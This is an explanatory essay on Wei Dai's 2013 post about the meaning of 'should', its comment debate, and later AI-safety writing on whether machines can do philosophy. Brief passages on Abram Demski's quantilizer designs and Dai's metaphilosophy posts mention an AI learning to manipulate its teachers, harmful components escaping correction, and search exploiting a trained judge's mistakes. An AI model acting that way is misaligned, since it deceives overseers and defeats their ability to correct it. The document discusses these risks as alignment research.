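# Wei Dai's "Normativity and Meta-Philosophy" and the question of whether AI can do philosophy correctly

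## What the 2013 post says about the word "should"

*Normativity and Meta-Philosophy* is an essay of about 400 words by Wei Dai on the meaning of the word "should". Dai, a computer engineer known for b-money, a design for digital cash that preceded Bitcoin, published it on 23 April 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay does not mention AI, but readers often treat it as part of Dai's writing on AI because Dai has argued elsewhere that powerful AI will need to reason well about philosophy.

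The essay belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, though it covers more than morality. Philosophers use "normativity" for whatever is common to claims about what one should do, believe or value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* starts with two remarks about a soft drink. "I've had two already" reports a fact, while "I shouldn't drink another" guides an action. Its examples of normative claims include moral ones (adultery is wrong), claims about belief (George has reason to distrust Benedict) and claims about beauty. Dai wanted to know what "should" has in common across these different uses. The answer leads into metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what doing it correctly would be.

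### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Dai begins by calling Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation of "should" unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, had developed that explanation in a long series of posts in 2008. He did this partly because he hoped to build a machine that would do what is right, so he needed to know what "right" referred to.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, started with how a brain comes to label things as right. If a train is about to hit a child and pressing a button would stop it, pressing the button is right because of its consequences. Someone can then ask why the child should live, and eventually there is no further consequence to cite. On his account, what remains is an enormous bundle of questions that a human mind asks about any situation, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, and whether they control their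 own lives. The bundle also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. "Right" and "should" are names for what this bundle computes, even though nobody can write it all down.

A property that minds compute can be real. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary creature whose brain automatically sees the remainder when a number of objects is divided by five. Seventeen apples look "two-ish" to it. The apples carry no physical mark of this remainder, but the creature would be correct to report 2 and wrong to report 3. He argued that moral judgements are true or false in the same way.

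The computation Yudkowsky calls "right" takes a situation as input, but not the person judging it. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would not become right, because "right" does not mean "whatever I now want". The word would still refer to the same questions as before, including whether anybody got killed. Murder would stay wrong even if the whole species took the pill and came to approve of it.

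Yudkowsky held that the standard for what people should do does not change when somebody tampers with their wishes. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), he therefore rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's summary of his view, which was roughly that a person should do whatever they would choose if fully informed. He argued by analogy that a calculator working out 2 + 3 can make a mistake, but one working out what it will itself display cannot, because any display would be correct. He thought human moral thinking is like ordinary arithmetic, so what people would value after long reflection is a good guide to what the standard contains.

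The view is attractive because it makes sense of the thought that slaveholders were in error and needs nothing beyond physics and logic. Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012) gives a further argument, adapted from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Most people agree that a god's command could not make it good to slaughter babies. Rewriting a stone tablet, or rearranging any other physical thing, could not make it good either. Yudkowsky reasoned that if no change to the state of the world would make it good, then its wrongness is a logical matter, closer to a truth about numbers than to a fact about where the atoms are.

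Dai's essay calls this "unsatisfactory" without rebutting it. Dai had given one of the reasons in June 2011, in a comment under Will Sawin's *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011). Dai took Yudkowsky to be saying that asking what one should value means asking what one's idealised, extrapolated wishes would endorse, and replied that extrapolation might be a practical way to find the answer even if it isn't what the question means. One could estimate the trillionth digit of pi by asking what people would conclude after enough thought, but "the trillionth digit of pi" doesn't mean "what people would conclude after enough thought". The point is sound, but Yudkowsky had made nearly the same one three years earlier with the two calculators. Their real disagreement is about whether a fixed standard exists for "should" to name, and whether all humans have the same one.

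### The pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a foreign standard is a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). He imagined a species that cares only about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, but the pebblesorters do not know this. They go by intuition, which becomes less reliable as the heaps get bigger. Long ago a leader named Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries educated pebblesorters came to reject 91, and all of those heaps were scattered, including some great works of art. This was right by the pebblesorters' own standard, since 91 = 7 × 13. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, the two factors of 1,957.

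The pebblesorters plan to build an AI, and most of them are sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine will see which heaps are correct. This reasoning is bad because a machine could understand prime numbers completely without trying to build heaps with a prime number of pebbles. Yudkowsky meant his human readers to notice the mistake and recognize their own reasoning in it.

So these creatures have argument, error and progress, much as humans have in morality. On Yudkowsky's account they are nonetheless not mistaken about what one should do, because they never ask. They ask which heaps are prime. In the 2012 post he said the same of a machine that wants only paperclips: it does not hold a false opinion about what is better, it computes something other than betterness. A careful translator would therefore not render the pebblesorters' word as plain "should" and would write "pebblesorter::should"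 instead. The double colon comes from programming languages such as C++, where it shows which part of a program a name belongs to. (Manfred, a commenter under Dai's post, credits the notation to Yudkowsky.)

Yudkowsky thought such prefixes would mostly be unnecessary between humans. Human brains share a common design, and he saw good reason to hope that many disagreements about values would fade if both sides knew all the facts and had a very long time to think. He made an exception for psychopaths.

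### Three sentences

Wei Dai answers with three sentences, each of which seems sensible given the right speaker and audience. One is what a pebblesorter might say on discovering a factorisation: "You should stop building piles of X pebbles because X = Y*Z." With X = 91, Y = 7 and Z = 13, this is the argument that Biko's followers needed to hear. An English translation needs some word for what the pebblesorter means here, and Dai suspects that few people besides Yudkowsky would object to "should".

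In the next example, the speaker is human. One gangster tells another, "We should kill that police informer and dump his body in the river." The sentence is horrible but easy to understand. Yudkowsky can treat it as a false statement about what is right, or he can say that the gangster is using a different word that sounds the same. Neither reading fits the conversation very well. The gangsters may not care whether the killing is consistent with humanity's considered values. They are discussing what to do about an informer, and they both know what counts as a reason.

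The remaining sentence has nothing to do with morality: "You should one-box in Newcomb's problem." It comes from decision theory, the study of which choice is rational, given what an agent believes and wants. Newcomb's problem is a standard puzzle of the field, with a section of its own in the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) that LessWrong readers had to hand. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the closed box alone, which is called one-boxing, or take both. Beforehand, a predictor has guessed which it will be, and has put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to one-box. Say that it is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. The average winnings, conditional on each choice, are then:

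- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

That seems to strongly favor taking one box. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, and nothing the player does now can change what is inside. Taking both therefore yields $1,000 more whether the million is there ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or not ($1,000 instead of nothing).

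Whatever "should" means in the sentence about one-boxing, it has to leave open which formula for rational choice is the right one. Decision theorists commonly say that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities (numbers for how much the agent values them), weighted by probability. Causal decision theory, one version of this idea, counts only what an act brings about, so it favours taking both boxes. In a reply under the post, Dai pointed out that if "should" simply meant "maximises expected utility according to causal decision theory", the sentence about one-boxing would be false by definition and the discussion would be over. But people kept discussing it, and the discussion produced new theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which favours one-boxing.

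### Dai's definition

Dai proposes that "should" usually means "better according to some shared, motivating standard or procedure of ...". Such a standard or procedure is whatever a person uses to rank options as better or worse, such as a moral code, a formula or a habit of argument. Dai does not say who has to share it, but the natural reading is the speaker and the audience, and commenters objected to this part. "Motivating" rules out standards that move nobody to act. A human can work out that 91 is composite without feeling any urge to scatter a heap of 91 pebbles, whereas a pebblesorter would treat the factorisation as a reason to do so. The gangsters share a code about informers. People who argue over Newcomb's problem share an interest in choosing rationally and some sense of what a good argument for a choice looks like, even though they have no agreed formula.

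Speakers occasionally use "should" in a second way, to try to instil a standard in someone who does not have it yet but is open to receiving it from them. Dai's example is a child. Hearing "you should share your toys" often enough is part of how a toddler acquires a standard, and a parent who says it may not be appealing to any standard the toddler already holds.

Apparent disagreements about what someone should do can then have two sources. People may apply the same standard and differ over what it favours, as the pebblesorters did when they went to war over 1,957, a dispute that factoring the number could settle. Or they may have different standards, and then no such calculation will settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction in 2012, using the example of three people quarrelling over how to divide a pie. They might be misapplying a shared idea of fairness, have the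 facts wrong, or attach different ideas to the word "fair", in which case they want different things. The two accounts are closer than Dai's opening suggests. Yudkowsky reserves "should" for one standard and adds a prefix for the others, while Dai lets everyone use "should" and relies on context to show which standard they mean.

### "Doing philosophy"

The post turns from normativity to metaphilosophy when Dai applies the definition to Dai's own case. In most areas, Dai writes, "my personal procedure of evaluation is something that might be called 'doing philosophy'". Many people apparently have no such procedure. Dai's example is a religious extremist who has learned from parents, teachers or peers to follow a rigid code in a holy book, and is not open to any philosophical argument Dai could offer. If one of them tells the other "you should not do that", they may have no common standard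 for judging the claim.

Dai says the theory is not fully satisfactory because Dai does not know what philosophy really is, and adds, "I'm not even sure it really is a thing". If "I should do A" means, for Dai, that A comes out better when one does philosophy about it, then Dai's "should" is only as definite as the phrase "doing philosophy". The pebblesorters could not state their rule either, but they had one, and anyone who found it could check a heap of 91 by dividing. Dai has no assurance that there is a similar rule behind philosophy.

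Four months earlier, in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), Dai had explained the worry in a reply to Yudkowsky's pie post. Mathematicians have a method for checking a proof, and if their system is consistent, a verified proof means that no proof of the opposite conclusion exists. Moral argument has no such check, and people constantly overturn one moral argument with another. For all anyone knows, Dai wrote, a person thinking about fairness may be taking a random walk, with conclusions that depend on their mood or the order in which they heard the arguments. If so, there may be no single set of values that even one person would reach on reflection, let alone a whole species. Dai claimed only that nobody had ruled this out. It is a more serious difficulty for Yudkowsky than the digit of pi, because his fixed standard includes the arguments that would move a person, and it is well defined only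 if those arguments lead to a particular conclusion.

Dai nevertheless claims three advantages for the 2013 account. It avoids awkward terms like "pebblesorter::should", though this is more a convenience than an argument. It does not require all humans to share the same morality in the end, so it would still work if humans did not agree as Yudkowsky hopes, and the gangster and the extremist can go on using the word as they always have. It also helps to explain how "should" in morality might relate to "should" in decision theory. The word has the same function in both but relies on a different standard or procedure.

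That last advantage has the same gap, because people who argue about Newcomb's problem are also doing philosophy. In the comments under *Morality Isn't Logical*, Dai granted that decision theory also lacks an agreed definition of correctness, but thought it reasonable to expect the right definition to be fairly simple. That expectation helps guide the search in decision theory, but it doesn't help with values, which may well turn out to be complicated.

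## Other accounts of "should" and the objections to Dai's

Dai's essay drew 56 comments, several of which offered a simpler account of "should" that would not rest on an undefined notion of "doing philosophy". One commenter wanted to reduce the word to utility, another wanted to ban it, and others treated it as a kind of command. The most damaging comment accepted Dai's general approach but objected to the word "shared" in his definition.

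### Reducing "should" to utility

In the highest-rated comment under Wei Dai's essay, a user called cousin_it proposed that sentences with "should" translate into descriptions such as "action A increases the value of utility function U", where U assigns a utility to each outcome. An agent that consistently maximised U would act once it believed the description, with no further persuasion. Humans only approximate such an agent, and talk can sway them. In cousin_it's view, "should" is murky to the extent that people fall short of being utility maximisers.

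The proposal explains why "should" moves people, and it turns a puzzling word into an ordinary description. Dai's reply was that nobody has an agreed way to write "action A increases the value of utility function U" as mathematics. If anyone had, decision theory would be solved. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, different ways of calculating the expected winnings favour different choices. So a decision theorist might sensibly say that we should express the phrase as some formula X. Applying cousin_it's translation to that sentence gives:

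- Original: We should express "A increases U" as X.
- Translation: Expressing "A increases U" as X increases U.

The translation ends with the phrase whose meaning is in dispute. If we read that phrase as X, the argument for X is circular. If we read it as a rival formula, Y, we can ask whether we should have used Y, and that question uses "should" again.

A commenter called Pentashagon tried to stop this regress by proposing that we choose the formula that leads to the actions with the most utility. But we would still need a way to decide how to count the results, as Newcomb's problem shows. If the player adopts a theory before the predictor makes its guess, even causal reasoning favours a one-boxing theory, since adopting it affects what goes into the closed box. Once the guess has been made, causal reasoning favours adopting a two-boxing theory.

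cousin_it did not see what anyone would gain by modelling the wish for a model, compared with attacking the problem directly. That may be good research advice. Dai's argument also leaves the translation standing for everyday cases, such as whether to take an umbrella, where all the formulas agree. It fails for the sentences people use when they choose between formulas, and Dai's definition was meant to cover those as well.

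### Banning the word

JoshuaZ wondered whether "should" had so many uses that it was hopeless and ought to be "tabooed", LessWrong's term for forbidding a word so that people have to say what they mean in other terms. This is often a good way to expose a merely verbal dispute. Dai thought it was risky because the replacement can have the wrong meaning, as causal decision theory's formula does in the sentence about one-boxing. He expected to keep using the word for the foreseeable future.

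TheOtherDave, another commenter, agreed that a bad replacement is a mistake but replied that using a word one cannot explain is no better, since people who cannot say what they mean by "should" have little reason to think they mean anything coherent, or that their listeners take them to mean the same thing. TheOtherDave had been about to type "So, what should I do instead?" but changed it to ask what would happen if one did something else. The new question is explicitly about consequences, which the old one perhaps wasn't, so the change lost something if duties matter apart from consequences. TheOtherDave thought that one has to make a best guess and accept the risk.

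An anonymous user objected that people use words well without being able to define them. For example, Bob asks Jill for the hammer with the black handle and gets it, though neither of them could define "has" or "are". TheOtherDave granted that being unable to define a word is only evidence of confusion, which other evidence can outweigh. Bob has such evidence because he can see what Jill handed him. Disputes about "should" rarely offer such a check, so TheOtherDave's doubt is reasonable. But the retyped question is also a small example of what Dai feared, because a careful writer replaced the word and may have changed the subject.

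### Commands and social pressure

TheOtherDave suggested that "should" may not describe anything, that "You should X" is roughly "X!", and that looking for the fact it states is like asking what "it" refers to in "It is raining". Viliam_Bur similarly suggested that the pebblesorter's, the gangster's and the decision theorist's sentences all put social pressure on the listener to do something, though the reasons behind them differ. When people say "I should", they are probably applying the same pressure to themselves.

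This accounts well for the parent who tells a toddler to share. Richard_Kennaway replied that a sentence can only create such pressure through what it means to the speaker and the listener, so the pressure cannot be its meaning. The account also faces a grammatical difficulty that philosophers call the Frege–Geach problem. "If we should kill the informer, we will need a boat" makes sense even when the speaker isn't urging anyone to do anything, but "Kill the informer!" cannot follow "if". Dai's definition handles this better because it treats the sentence as a claim about a standard, and the pressure arises because the standard motivates the people who hold it.

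### The enriched uranium currency

An anonymous commenter objected to the word "shared" in Dai's account. If Dai is right, the commenter argued, it should sound odd to say "we should switch to an enriched uranium currency" and then add that nobody else shares one's standards or procedure of evaluation. But it doesn't sound odd, and people with unpopular opinions say this sort of thing all the time.

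CoffeeStain defended Dai, arguing that the speaker and the audience presumably share some more basic desire, which the speaker thinks uranium would satisfy. The first commenter replied that "This is our custom, but no one does it that way" needs explaining because customs do involve something shared, whereas "You should X, though you wouldn't accept any standard that would recommend that" does not. CoffeeStain then suggested that the speaker also means that the listener should accept the standard that recommends X, according to some third standard they both hold, perhaps one about what makes moral beliefs rational.

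People may well share a deeper standard in the case of money, since almost everyone wants a currency that works. But to use this as a general defence, Dai would have to assume that people always share a deeper standard. All humans would then have a common basis for settling what they should do, which is close to the assumption of Yudkowsky's that Dai was glad to avoid. If people sometimes don't share a deeper standard, the counterexample still holds. Dai's own example of a religious extremist is such a case. When the extremist says "you should not do that" to Dai, Dai understands the sentence, even though they may have no common standard for it to refer to. Dai's secondary use of "should", for instilling a standard, only covers listeners who are open to receiving one.

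The simplest repair is to drop "shared" and let "should" refer to whatever standard the speaker is putting forward. The usual objection is that people with different standards would then never disagree. The extremist would be saying that an act is bad according to the holy book, Dai that it is fine according to philosophical argument, and both could be right.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), two philosophers of language, replied to this objection in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, published the same year as Dai's essay. They began with a case from R. M. Hare, in which a missionary who uses "good" to praise the meek meets cannibals who use it to praise people who collect many scalps. The missionary and the cannibals disagree, and Hare inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell rejected the inference. In their plainest counterexample,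 one person says "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom", and another says no, there are two. On a common analysis of number words, the sentences literally mean "at least one" and "at least two", so both are true. The speakers still disagree, because each has conveyed an exact number.

In another example, Oscar and Callie are cooking together and have both tasted the chili. Oscar says that it is spicy and Callie says that it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each is right by their own threshold for "spicy". They are negotiating that threshold, which matters in practice because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they all call a dish spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how to use a word that people carry on by using it. They argued only that a real disagreement does not prove a shared meaning, not that every moral dispute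 works this way.

This rescues most of Dai's account. The uranium enthusiast and the extremist are each proposing a standard. It also makes Dai's secondary use of "should" far more common than Dai supposed, since adults with firm standards constantly press them on each other. But the regress remains. Plunkett and Sundell describe Oscar as accepting that "we should use 'spicy'" in a way that fits the chili, and the "should" in that claim needs a standard too. Their account explains how two people can really disagree without a common standard, but it gives them no way to find out who is right.

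Stephen Finlay argues in *‘Ought’* that "ought" and "must" are relative to an end, an account that doesn't rely on sharing at all. "If you want to go to Harlem, you must take the A train" means roughly that in every possibility in which you get to Harlem, you take the A train first. "Ought" is weaker, requiring this only in most of those possibilities. Finlay argues against the standard theory in linguistics, which ranks possibilities by how well they satisfy a set of goals. Suppose you would also like to kiss the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy, who will be on the A train. Some versions of the standard theory then imply that "To go to Harlem, you have to kiss Ruud van Nistelrooy" is true. Finlay's account avoids this, because you can get to Harlem without kissing him. Finlay is sympathetic to the view that even moral "oughts" are implicitly about means to some end, though he admits it is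 controversial.

In Finlay's account, ends play the role that standards play in Dai's, and people don't have to share the same ends. Newcomb's problem is harder for Finlay, because one-boxers and two-boxers have the same end and disagree about what serves it. If half of 200 players take one box and the predictor is right 99% of the time, 99 of the 100 players who leave with the million took one box. If "most possibilities" means most of the cases in which a player gets the million, the player ought to take one box. Two-boxers will say that this is the wrong way to count, since the money was already in place. This returns to Dai's reply to cousin_it that people also use "should" to argue about how an action has to be related to an end.

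### A learner that accepts the regress

In *Learning Normativity* (November 2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski accepted that the questions never stop and asked whether a machine could learn anyway. He used "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in roughly the sense people convey with "should".

His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes, and linguists still cannot write down all the rules of English. No body of text, list of rules or human judge is completely reliable about correct usage, yet nearly everyone learns it. Demski thought human values were similar, in that programmers do not know how to write them down for a machine. They could have the machine learn them, but then they must specify how it learns, and a mistake there could lead it to manipulate its teachers. They could have it learn how to learn, but then they must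 specify how it does that, which raises the same problem again.

Demski wanted a single learner that takes feedback at every level and carries lessons from one level to another. People could tell it that an answer was wrong, that it had reached a right answer by bad reasoning, or that it had misunderstood an earlier comment. It might discover that someone's feedback is worse just before lunch, or that people use "weird" sometimes to mean "unusual" and sometimes to mean "bad".

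Demski sketched a design built from quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a range of fairly safe options and ranks them by a value function. Because the ranking may be wrong, it picks at random from the top few per cent rather than the single highest-ranked option. If one in a million of the fairly safe options would be catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. In his design, each option is a package that contains an answer and its own value function, range of safe options and setting for how hard to optimise. The system draws three packages, takes one of these ingredients from each, and uses them to select a new package. It repeats this until further rounds make no difference. Feedback about any level then counts for the packages that got that level right and against those that got it wrong.

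In a companion post, *Normativity*, Demski (2020) observed that what a person should do depends on their goals and beliefs, how to handle uncertainty about goals, which decision theory is right, and how to handle uncertainty about that. He used "normativity" for everything one would learn by unpacking "should" forever, and described his approach as most directly a way to solve metaphilosophy. It would fill the gap that Dai left, without defining philosophy. People would give the machine several rough descriptions of good reasoning, point out the flaws in each, and comment on how it reasons about the flaws. He expected that after finitely many levels of feedback, the machine's uncertainty about what people mean would be close enough to their own.

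A commenter, Bunthut, saw a tension in this. The process has to run inside some formal system whose assumptions the machine cannot revise, but if the machine could revise anything, only physics would limit where it ended up. Demski compared the fixed part to a programmable computer, whose rigid hardware imposes very little on the programs it runs. He wanted something more constrained than that but less constrained than Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that can learn any computable pattern but can never revise Bayes's rule, its formula for updating probabilities. This is a fair but incomplete answer, because it weakens the fixed assumptions but somebody still has to choose them well.

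The choice matters because different starting points could lead to different conclusions. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, pointed out that self-examining processes need not all agree about norms. He also doubted the language example, since journalism and fiction have different norms and no single ideal of correct usage applies to both. Dai's worry that moral argument is a random walk is relevant here too, because a machine that learns philosophy from human comments could reproduce that random walk.

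Demski himself found two faults in his design. The rule for turning feedback into updates was permanently fixed, so the machine could not really learn to reinterpret what people told it. Harmful packages present at the start could also select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, so that they could no longer be corrected. His revised design, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020), takes human feedback literally in the first round and lets later rounds interpret it more intelligently. But by then he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round can multiply the risk of catastrophe, and with the figures above, a naive calculation leaves no safety guarantee after three rounds.

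Demski pursued the goal for longer than he pursued the design. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* he wrote that he was fairly satisfied with his criteria but not with his explanation of why they mattered, and he kept adding to a series of posts called *Pointing at Normativity*. He later turned to trust. *Seeking Collaborators* describes a project on when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its desirable properties. He thought this depended mainly on whether the agent can trust its own later reasoning. He now supervises research on when humans can justifiably trust AI systems.

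## Dai's argument that AI must be able to do philosophy

Dai had treated philosophy as a problem for AI three years before the essay on "should". *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, posted in July 2010, considers how anyone could build a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI that reliably does good. The builders would have only decades, and they seemed to need either to solve most of the open problems in philosophy or to understand what philosophy is well enough to program a machine to do it. Dai wasn't optimistic, but thought the second task slightly easier, or at least less explored.

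The mystery of the title is why humans can do philosophy at all. People started with no concept of probability, developed expected value and Bayesian updating, and then found reasons to think that even these were wrong or incomplete. Evolution is very unlikely to have selected our forager ancestors for this ability. Dai also thought that a highly intelligent mind could lack it. His example is a machine that maximises expected utility and starts from the "universal prior", the initial set of probabilities in Solomonoff induction. The prior assigns zero probability to any world that no computer program could generate, so no evidence could convince the machine that it lived in one. A human who studies the prior can see that this may be a mistake.

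Dai had three possible explanations for why humans can do philosophy and this machine cannot, and no way to choose between them. Perhaps nearly all minds can do philosophy and this machine is an exception, perhaps evolution produced the ability as a side effect, or perhaps humans were lucky. The answer matters for AI because a clever machine will probably have the ability if nearly all minds do, but someone will have to build it in if humans were lucky.

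### Wrong answers that look right

In August 2013, four months after the essay on "should", Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* questioned the plans of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI hoped that a small, careful team would design a Friendly AI and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai asked how such a team could ever meet that standard, since any design rests on philosophical assumptions, many of which might then govern the world permanently. Philosophers have fully settled almost none of their significant problems, and judging by that record, a new team would not settle a whole range of them either.

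One commenter thought the record was misleading, because a question stops counting as philosophy once somebody answers it. Dai replied that the questions that left philosophy were generally ones whose answers people could check by proof or experiment, and that the questions involved in designing a Friendly AI did not seem to be of that kind.

Yudkowsky expected the true answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once the confusion was gone. Dai pointed out that the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, fits in a single bit but is hard to justify. Nobody has an equivalent of proof for philosophical answers, so people can only gain confidence in an idea slowly, by trying and failing to find holes in it or to find a better one.

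Yudkowsky also gave little weight to other philosophers' failures, because their ways of thinking seemed nothing like his own. Dai answered that he did not mind if MIRI failed to solve the problems and wasted its donors' money, but feared that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". He pointed out that the inventors of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction had all missed problems that others later found. This is a good reply, because those inventors were clear thinkers.

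Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with Yudkowsky on many of these points, raised a different objection by asking for one hard philosophical problem that people must solve before human-level AI arrives. He suggested building machines that pursue what we would have wanted if we had thought longer, or that leave their owners in control and free to make further choices. Dai could not name one problem that applied to every design, because he thought each design had its own. The first of Christiano's designs, for example, required someone to say what "thought longer" means. Christiano replied that people can often achieve something without formally defining it, and that a goal can usually be reached in many ways, so it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step.

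Dai then argued from competition. While careful people worked out how to stay in control of each new kind of AI, people with short horizons, or with values simple enough to hand to a machine, would already be using it. The careful people would therefore own a shrinking share of the future. This is a serious worry, but it differs from the earlier claim that every design must fail, because here philosophical difficulty puts only some people at a disadvantage.

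### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In February 2019 Dai gave the case its most compact form, in a post called *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. It has three steps:

1. A good long-term future depends on right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard.
2. There are only a few known ways for a world with powerful AI to arrive at those answers.
3. Given human weakness, competition and the difficulty of coordinating, something is likely to go wrong on each of them.

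Dai concludes that there are fewer ways for AI to go well than it seems, even if engineers learn to make AI do what they intend. He originally saw three and later added two that other people had suggested. The drawbacks below come partly from his other posts.

| Way for things to go right | Drawback |
|---|---|
| People solve the important problems first and program in the answers | Philosophers rarely settle anything, and a mistake could become permanent |
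| People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in | Hardly anyone is working on it, and Dai reports little progress |
| AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans | Nobody could tell whether the copy was good enough |
| Everyone halts technological progress before space colonisation and reflects, perhaps for thousands or millions of years | The world must coordinate, and the people reflecting can go astray |
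| AIs obey their users, and enough users care about philosophy to protect their share of the universe until they have answers | People are easy to manipulate, and less careful users may get ahead |

The list is a better answer to Christiano than the one Dai gave in 2013, because it grants that there are several ways and examines each. Christiano's proposal is close to the last. But the argument depends heavily on its first step. Dai thinks that a civilisation with the wrong philosophical ideas could waste nearly everything of value, but if most of what makes a future good is uncontroversial, such as an end to disease and poverty, it could be wrong about a lot of philosophy and still do well. Dai's claim is plausible for some questions, such as which artificial minds can suffer, since the future may contain enormous numbers of them. It is less obviously true of free will.

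### Why philosophy is hard to copy

Dai's fullest account of what philosophy might be is *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, also from February 2019. It starts from the idea that people do philosophy when they have no established method for answering a question. This usually happens when the question is unlike those they learned from. Engineers call this a distributional shift, and machine-learning systems handle it badly, often extrapolating more or less at random. Humans sometimes notice that a question is unfamiliar and feel confused, for instance when they ask whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern. They can then reason about the question, and may even generalise correctly.

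A commenter suggested that this kind of confusion is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails. An agent that initially treated every bias as equally likely would raise its estimate of tails on the next toss from about 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and its beliefs would become more spread out. This account fits the coin because the agent considered every possible bias from the start, but it doesn't fit someone who suspects they haven't considered the right answer about insects. Dai's 2010 machine had the same problem with its prior.

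Dai thinks philosophy may be able to handle any problem, but so slowly that people use it to find faster methods. For example, philosophers stopped answering scientific questions one by one and worked on scientific method. They also developed logic for mathematics and decision theory for choices. Metaphilosophy would similarly look for a faster way to do philosophy.

Philosophy's slowness may be unavoidable. Dai likens mathematics to the complexity class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check once found. A philosophical claim has to survive objections, then objections to the replies, and so on. In complexity theory, adding another round of "for every objection there is a reply" generally seems to give a harder class of problems. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question.

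Dai compares philosophy to a device that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes down an answer and stops. Schmidhuber's general version can change what it wrote. It solves a problem if it makes only finitely many changes and its last answer is right, even if it never stops running. For example, no ordinary Turing machine can determine for every program whether it will ever halt. The general machine writes "no", starts running the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program halts. It makes at most one change and its final answer is always correct, but a person who sees "no" can never tell whether that answer is final.

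If humanity is such a machine, Dai advises learning how it works and making copies. Until then the safe course is to protect it, perhaps by halting technological progress, or by having AIs take their goals from simulated humans in a sheltered environment. Training a model to imitate the machine's behaviour is riskier, because part of the machine's internal state may be hidden, and someone who doesn't know how the original works has no good way to check that the imitation would settle on the same answers.

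Dai makes this concrete by dividing philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A. Propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- B. Evaluate the ones already proposed.
- C. Update a hidden state, in response to past arguments, that changes how one does A and B.

For example, someone who has spent a month on Newcomb's problem may come to distrust a kind of argument that used to seem obvious, and will then look for different arguments and judge them differently. Dai thought A very hard to copy because there are few examples to learn from, and C because nobody can observe the state. Dai thought machine learning might seem able to copy B, since people's verdicts on arguments can serve as training data. An ordinary search algorithm could then look for the arguments the trained judge rates highest. But a powerful search may find arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes, and a judge without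 C could not learn from those mistakes.

Language models have weakened the claim about A. Dai published the post a few days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and current models produce arguments, objections and replies on almost any philosophical topic. But examples of people inventing a new way to think, as the founders of probability theory did, remain scarce, and a model could produce familiar kinds of argument fluently without ever inventing a new way to think. The claim about C has also weakened, though less. A model that predicts what a philosopher will write next has to infer something about the philosopher's state of mind, and its own written reasoning changes what it writes afterwards. A hidden state can therefore be partly learnable. But published papers mostly record what people concluded, and much less of how their sense of a good argument changed.

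B now looks harder than the post implied. Training a judge requires verdicts that are mostly right, and experts in philosophy disagree about which verdicts are right. Better models alone also don't solve Dai's more basic problem, which is that nobody can check an imitation against answers the original hasn't reached yet.

Another commenter proposed a partial check. Researchers could build better and better models of philosophy, compare them with human reasoning kept out of the training data, and act only in ways that most of the models rated as acceptable. Dai thought this much riskier than giving excellent researchers and philosophers a safe place to work without time pressure. The models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody yet knows exists.

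### Why so few people work on it

By 2023 Dai was asking why so few other people were interested in metaphilosophy. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how he became interested in it himself. He was drawn to science at about 10, the philosophy of science at 15, probability theory at 20 and decision theory at 25, each time by asking where the previous subject came from. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so at about 35 he turned to metaphilosophy. He estimated that 90 to 99% of the people who reached each stage did not go on to the next. At 45 he was making little progress alone, and he had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find without hearing anyone mention the subject.

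Dai described the positions of four unnamed people he knew. Person A expected the first human-level AI to gain a big lead and, if aligned, to make digital copies of human minds that could then handle the philosophy. Person B had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent and was fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to discuss it. Person C kept the subject at the back of their mind while working on other things. Person D thought it important and neglected, but was better suited to the problem of getting AI to do what its users intend. Each position is reasonable for one person to hold, but together they leave nobody working on the problem.

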